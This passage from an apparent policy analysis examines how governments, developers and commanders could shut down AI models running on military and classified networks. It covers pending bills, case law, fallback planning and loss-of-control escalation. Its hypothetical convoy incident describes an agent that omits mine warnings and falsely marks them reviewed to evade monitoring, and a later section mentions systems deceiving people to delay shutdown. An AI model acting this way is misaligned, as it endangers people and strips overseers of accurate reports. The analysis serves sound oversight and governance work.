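| Government region: cut off users | Only by asking the operator | Yes | Only its own |
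| Government region: confirm the stop | No | Yes | Only from the operator's records |
| Classified network: stop inference | No | Yes, through cleared staff | Yes |
| Classified network: cut off users | No | Yes | Yes |
| Classified network: confirm the stop | No | Yes, for the machines it runs | Yes, if it knows where every copy is |
| Vehicle or forward base: stop inference | No | No | The unit can; headquarters needs a working link |
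| Vehicle or forward base: cut off users | No | No | The unit can; headquarters needs a working link |
| Vehicle or forward base: confirm the stop | No | No | The unit can; headquarters relies on its report |

Confirming a shutdown becomes difficult when there are many copies of the model. If forty units have each loaded it from a disk, headquarters can order them all to stop using it. To confirm that they have, headquarters needs an up-to-date list of the copies and an answer from every unit. A unit keeping radio silence may not answer for days.

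### Which controls remain on a closed network

Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describe kill switches at several levels, from chips and data centres to the software and communications that let a model act. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party with technical control of the switch, which may not be the developer. Most of these levels remain when a model runs on a closed network, but their intervention owners change.

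Blocking internet addresses would have no effect, because no traffic reaches the model from the internet. The network's administrators can still block internal addresses, separate the model's servers from the intelligence databases, withdraw users' access to the model, or block the harness, the software that lets a model use tools. Blocking the harness is a good first step against a misbehaving agent, because the model can then no longer change files or send messages, but analysts can still ask it questions.

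Someone at the data centre can also disconnect a single chip or cut the power to the building, including its backup supply. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists two more hardware controls: chip kill-switches and limits on interconnects (the links over which chips exchange data). Slower links would slow down a model spread over many chips.

A manufacturer cannot remotely trigger a chip's kill-switch if the chip is on a closed network. It could instead design chips that need a new licence code every 30 days, and stop the model by withholding the code. The shutdown could take up to a month, and the armed forces would have to trust the manufacturer to keep supplying codes during a war. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum already directs agencies not to let a supplier disable a system that missions depend on without the government's approval.

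### One incident under the three texts

Suppose the command uses the model as an agent that reads reports, plans convoys and books vehicles, and tells it to keep deliveries on schedule. The model begins leaving out mine warnings that would delay a convoy and marks them as reviewed so that the monitoring software raises no alarm. A mine then injures three soldiers, and an analyst discovers the omissions by comparing the plan with the original reports. The command runs the model on a classified network and at two forward bases. The same version also runs in a government cloud region and serves civilian customers.

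SB 1047 would have required the developer to be able to shut down the copies it controlled, including the commercial service and, depending on the contract, perhaps the copy in the government region. It would have required an actual shutdown only if the incident met the conditions in the developer's own safety protocol. Three injuries are far below the mass casualties the bill was meant to prevent, so a protocol written around that danger might not have required a shutdown.

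If the developer had gone ahead anyway, it would have stopped the civilian copies, which had harmed nobody, but not the copies that planned the convoy. The bill's separate duty for operators of computing clusters would hardly have helped, because it applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train a very large model, and planning convoys takes far less.

Under California's 2026 proposals, the developer would already have a containment protocol that independent verifiers had checked. The developer could begin by suspending agents that do similar work for other customers, then try to reproduce the fault on a test copy and warn the armed forces. If the incident counted as critical, the developer would also have to report it to the state within 48 hours.

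The state could order a shutdown in an emergency, but Lost Coast Outpost describes this power as meant for companies that refuse to contain a faulty system. A developer that had contained every copy it could reach would not be refusing, so the state would have no reason to issue an order, even though the military copies were still running.

H.R. 9917 would reach furthest. The model concealed an action from a monitor, which the bill counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt. The secretary of homeland security could order the developer to suspend one pattern of use, such as unsupervised convoy planning, without suspending the rest of the service. If the cloud company earned enough from the model to come under the bill, the secretary could also order it to stop the copy on the classified network. The secretary could not stop the copies at the forward bases, because the units run them themselves.

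A company under such an order would also have to notify users where it could, so the military command might be warned about copies that nobody could order it to stop. But the bill does not specify when an order ends or what evidence would justify restarting the model, so a command that lost the service could not plan for its return. Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a company whose shutdown control failed for technical reasons would not be fined if it repaired the defect within 30 days of discovering it.

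All three texts depend on someone outside the command learning what happened. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the U.S. Senate on 2 June 2026, would solve half of this problem by requiring companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon to report incidents to it. They would have to report the theft of weights or tampering with training data within 72 hours, and dangerous behaviour, such as a model taking unauthorised action, within seven days. Under the bill, the Pentagon would have heard about the fault if the developer had noticed it among its civilian customers.

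In the convoy example, however, the command notices the fault before the developer does. Gillibrand's bill would require the Pentagon to inform the armed services committees of Congress within seven days, but it would not require anyone to inform the developer. The developer could keep selling the model without knowing about the fault.

### What a state can order

A state cannot regulate the federal government's operations unless Congress clearly allows it, a rule known as intergovernmental immunity. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that Kentucky could not require federal installations, including two Army bases, to obtain state air-pollution permits. By the same reasoning, California could not order an Army unit to stop running a model.

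Companies that supply the government have less protection. In the leading case, *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court upheld a state rule that made out-of-state suppliers label liquor they sold to military bases. Under the Court's test, a state law is invalid if it regulates the federal government directly, or discriminates against the government or those who deal with it. A California law that treated the Air Force like any other customer would have a fair chance of passing this test, at least for the commercial service.

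A state order to shut down a government cloud region would be much harder to defend. In *Geo Group v. Newsom* (2022), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not apply its ban on private detention centres to a company holding immigrants for the federal government. Although the ban regulated a contractor, it would have let the state override a federal decision about how to carry out federal work. A state order to switch off the machines that plan military operations would similarly override such a decision. H.R. 9917 avoids this problem because it would be a federal law.

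### Who may inspect a classified copy

California's proposals rely on independent verifiers, who could not enter a classified data centre without security clearances. Only the federal executive branch grants clearances, which can take a long time to obtain, and under *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) courts seldom review a refusal. Even a cleared verifier would need an official reason to see particular information, and a state licence would not provide one.

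Splitting the testing would be more practical. State-licensed verifiers could test the shutdown procedure on the developer's own copies of the model, and federal testers with security clearances could repeat the test on the classified network. The state would have to accept that it might never see the federal results.

The Homeland Security inspectors who would check compliance with an order under H.R. 9917 can hold clearances. But the bill does not mention access to military sites, so they might still need the Pentagon's permission to enter.

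### A civilian order and the chain of command

Operational orders pass from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the commanders of the major commands. The secretary of homeland security is not in this chain. An order under H.R. 9917 would therefore bind the cloud company but not the officer who depends on its service.

A cloud company's technician in a classified data centre might receive a shutdown order from Homeland Security while the commander insists that the model stay on. Disobeying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day, but obeying it could breach a contract term, required by the June memorandum, that forbids the company to disable a mission system without the government's approval. The company would argue that the order was itself that approval, though the Pentagon might reply that only its own officials could give it.

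The president could settle the dispute, but perhaps not in time. Congress could prevent the dispute by specifying in the bill whose instruction prevails on a military network. The Pentagon's instruction should prevail when a fault endangers only the operation itself, because its commanders know what a halt would interrupt. Homeland Security has a stronger claim if the model is attacking systems outside the network.

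### Stopping the model or leaving it running

Military users can lose a model with very little warning. Lawfare reports that when the US government made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals in June 2026, the order also covered those at allied institutions. A headquarters that had stopped planning by hand would have had to relearn it within days.

A simple calculation helps to compare the harm from stopping a faulty model with the harm from keeping it. Suppose a planning staff handles 60 requests a day with the model and 15 without it. A fault makes 5% of the model's plans dangerous, and reviewers catch four-fifths of these. If the model keeps running, the number of dangerous plans that get through each day is

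60 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.6.

Shutting the model down would leave 45 requests a day unanswered. Stopping is the better choice if one dangerous plan does more harm than 75 unanswered requests (45 ÷ 0.6 = 75). A dangerous plan almost certainly does more harm than that in a quiet week, when most requests are for routine deliveries that can wait. During a retreat, an unanswered request may mean that wounded soldiers get no transport, so the staff may do less harm by keeping the model running.

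Staged restriction can be better than either choice. Suppose the model plans only the 20 most urgent deliveries each day and the staff compare every plan with the original reports, which raises the share of dangerous plans they catch to 98%. The staff would still have time to plan 10 more deliveries by hand, so they would handle 30 requests a day, twice as many as without the model. Only one dangerous plan would get through every 50 days on average.

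These figures apply to faults that reviewers can see. A model that falsely marks warnings as reviewed misleads those reviewers, so the staff should not trust their usual estimate of how many errors they catch. The calculation also leaves out harm to people outside the command. On a closed network, a faulty planning model mainly endangers its users and the people affected by their decisions. An agent in a government cloud region with internet access might also break into a hospital's systems, which is a strong reason to stop it sooner.

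### Detecting loss of control and escalating the response

Loss of control means that people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection relies on tests before release and on the developer's monitoring afterwards.

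The developer usually cannot monitor a model on a closed network, and the model may behave differently in an operation than it did in a test. The armed forces therefore need their own monitors and logs that the model cannot alter. In the convoy example, a separate program could count the incoming mine warnings and check that each one appeared in a plan or that a named person had dismissed it.

A command needs a scale of severity to decide how strongly to respond. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) proposes three degrees: deviation, which causes limited harm; bounded loss of control, which causes great damage and is difficult but not impossible to contain; and strict loss of control, which means human extinction. The convoy incident would be a deviation, serious enough to suspend the model's planning work but not to shut the model down worldwide. H.R. 9917 has no such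 scale, so the secretary would have to judge how severe an incident was.

The same fault could do much more damage if the model could also issue orders or direct drones. Apollo Research, which counts military use among the high-stakes settings, recommends giving a system only the permissions its task requires. A planning model, for example, could draft convoy orders but not send them. This precaution has little downside and limits the damage even before anyone detects a fault.

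Colgan and colleagues list possible responses to a loss of control in order of escalation. The first is monitoring, followed by cutting network connections and revoking passwords, a shutdown by the developer, and a shutdown of the data centre. The last are compelling internet companies to disconnect the system and cutting off its grid power. On a closed, military-run network, commanders could take most of these steps without a court order or a company's cooperation.

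The people responsible for shutting down the model would still have to agree that something was wrong. Colgan and colleagues warn that a response can fail because nobody decides quickly enough that control has been lost, and that a capable system could cause this delay by deceiving people or falsifying the data they see. A military staff that relies on the model for information about the battlefield is especially vulnerable, so it should receive some reports directly rather than through the model's summaries.

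China has published a more formal procedure for civilian services. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes guidelines with four levels of severity and four phases: preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. For a military model, preparation would include listing every copy of the model and practising without it. Recovery would include a test the model must pass before returning to service, the step missing from H.R. 9917.

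### Who should hold the switch

Gillibrand's bill would keep the decision to shut down a model within the armed forces. For each high-consequence use of AI, the secretary of defense would have to identify an accountable person, or chain of people, with the "authority and practical ability" to pause or deactivate the system. Combining intelligence or recommending targets for lethal operations would automatically count as high-consequence, while convoy planning would count only if the secretary designated it.

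Before such a system entered operational use, the U.S. Senate text would require a senior official to ensure that operators had clear shutdown procedures and knew when they had to use them. The official would have to be at least an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The text also requires fallback procedures for continuing the mission.

A military authority is best placed to hold the switch for copies on classified networks and at forward bases, because only it can reach all of them and it knows which operations a halt would interrupt. But a commander who depends on the model may explain away signs of a fault, so any trained operator should be able to pause the model's work on a task without asking permission. After a suspected fault, someone outside the operation who has seen the logs should have to approve the restart. A central office also needs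 the power to suspend a version of the model everywhere, since an analyst at one base may not know that another base uses it.

The developer should keep the power to shut down the commercial service. Civilians use it too, and a military veto could leave a faulty model running for millions of people. The armed forces can protect themselves by not using this service for urgent work.

The government cloud region is a harder case, because a halt could disrupt an operation and a delay could endanger outsiders. A contract could let the cloud company cut the model's internet access immediately but require an hour's notice before it stops inference, so that the command can switch to a fallback. The company should not have to wait if the model is resisting control or if cutting its internet access has not contained it.

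A command needs to have a fallback ready before it has to shut a model down in an emergency. An earlier version of the same model is the easiest to install but may have the same fault as the one being shut down. Another developer's model is less likely to share the fault, but it needs its own security approval and may respond differently to the same instructions. The command should keep the second model loaded and give it some real work every week. A forward base may have room for only one model, so its staff need to practise planning convoys by hand.

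Allied forces that use American models have an additional problem, since neither they nor their governments control whether the models are shut down. The European Union's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud and AI services into four levels of assurance. According to Lawfare, the highest level would require control of the whole supply chain without interference from outside the EU, and government agencies would have to match sensitive work to a suitable level. A European headquarters that applied the highest level would be much less exposed to an American shutdown order. But it would probably have to use a less capable model, because the strongest ones come from American companies.
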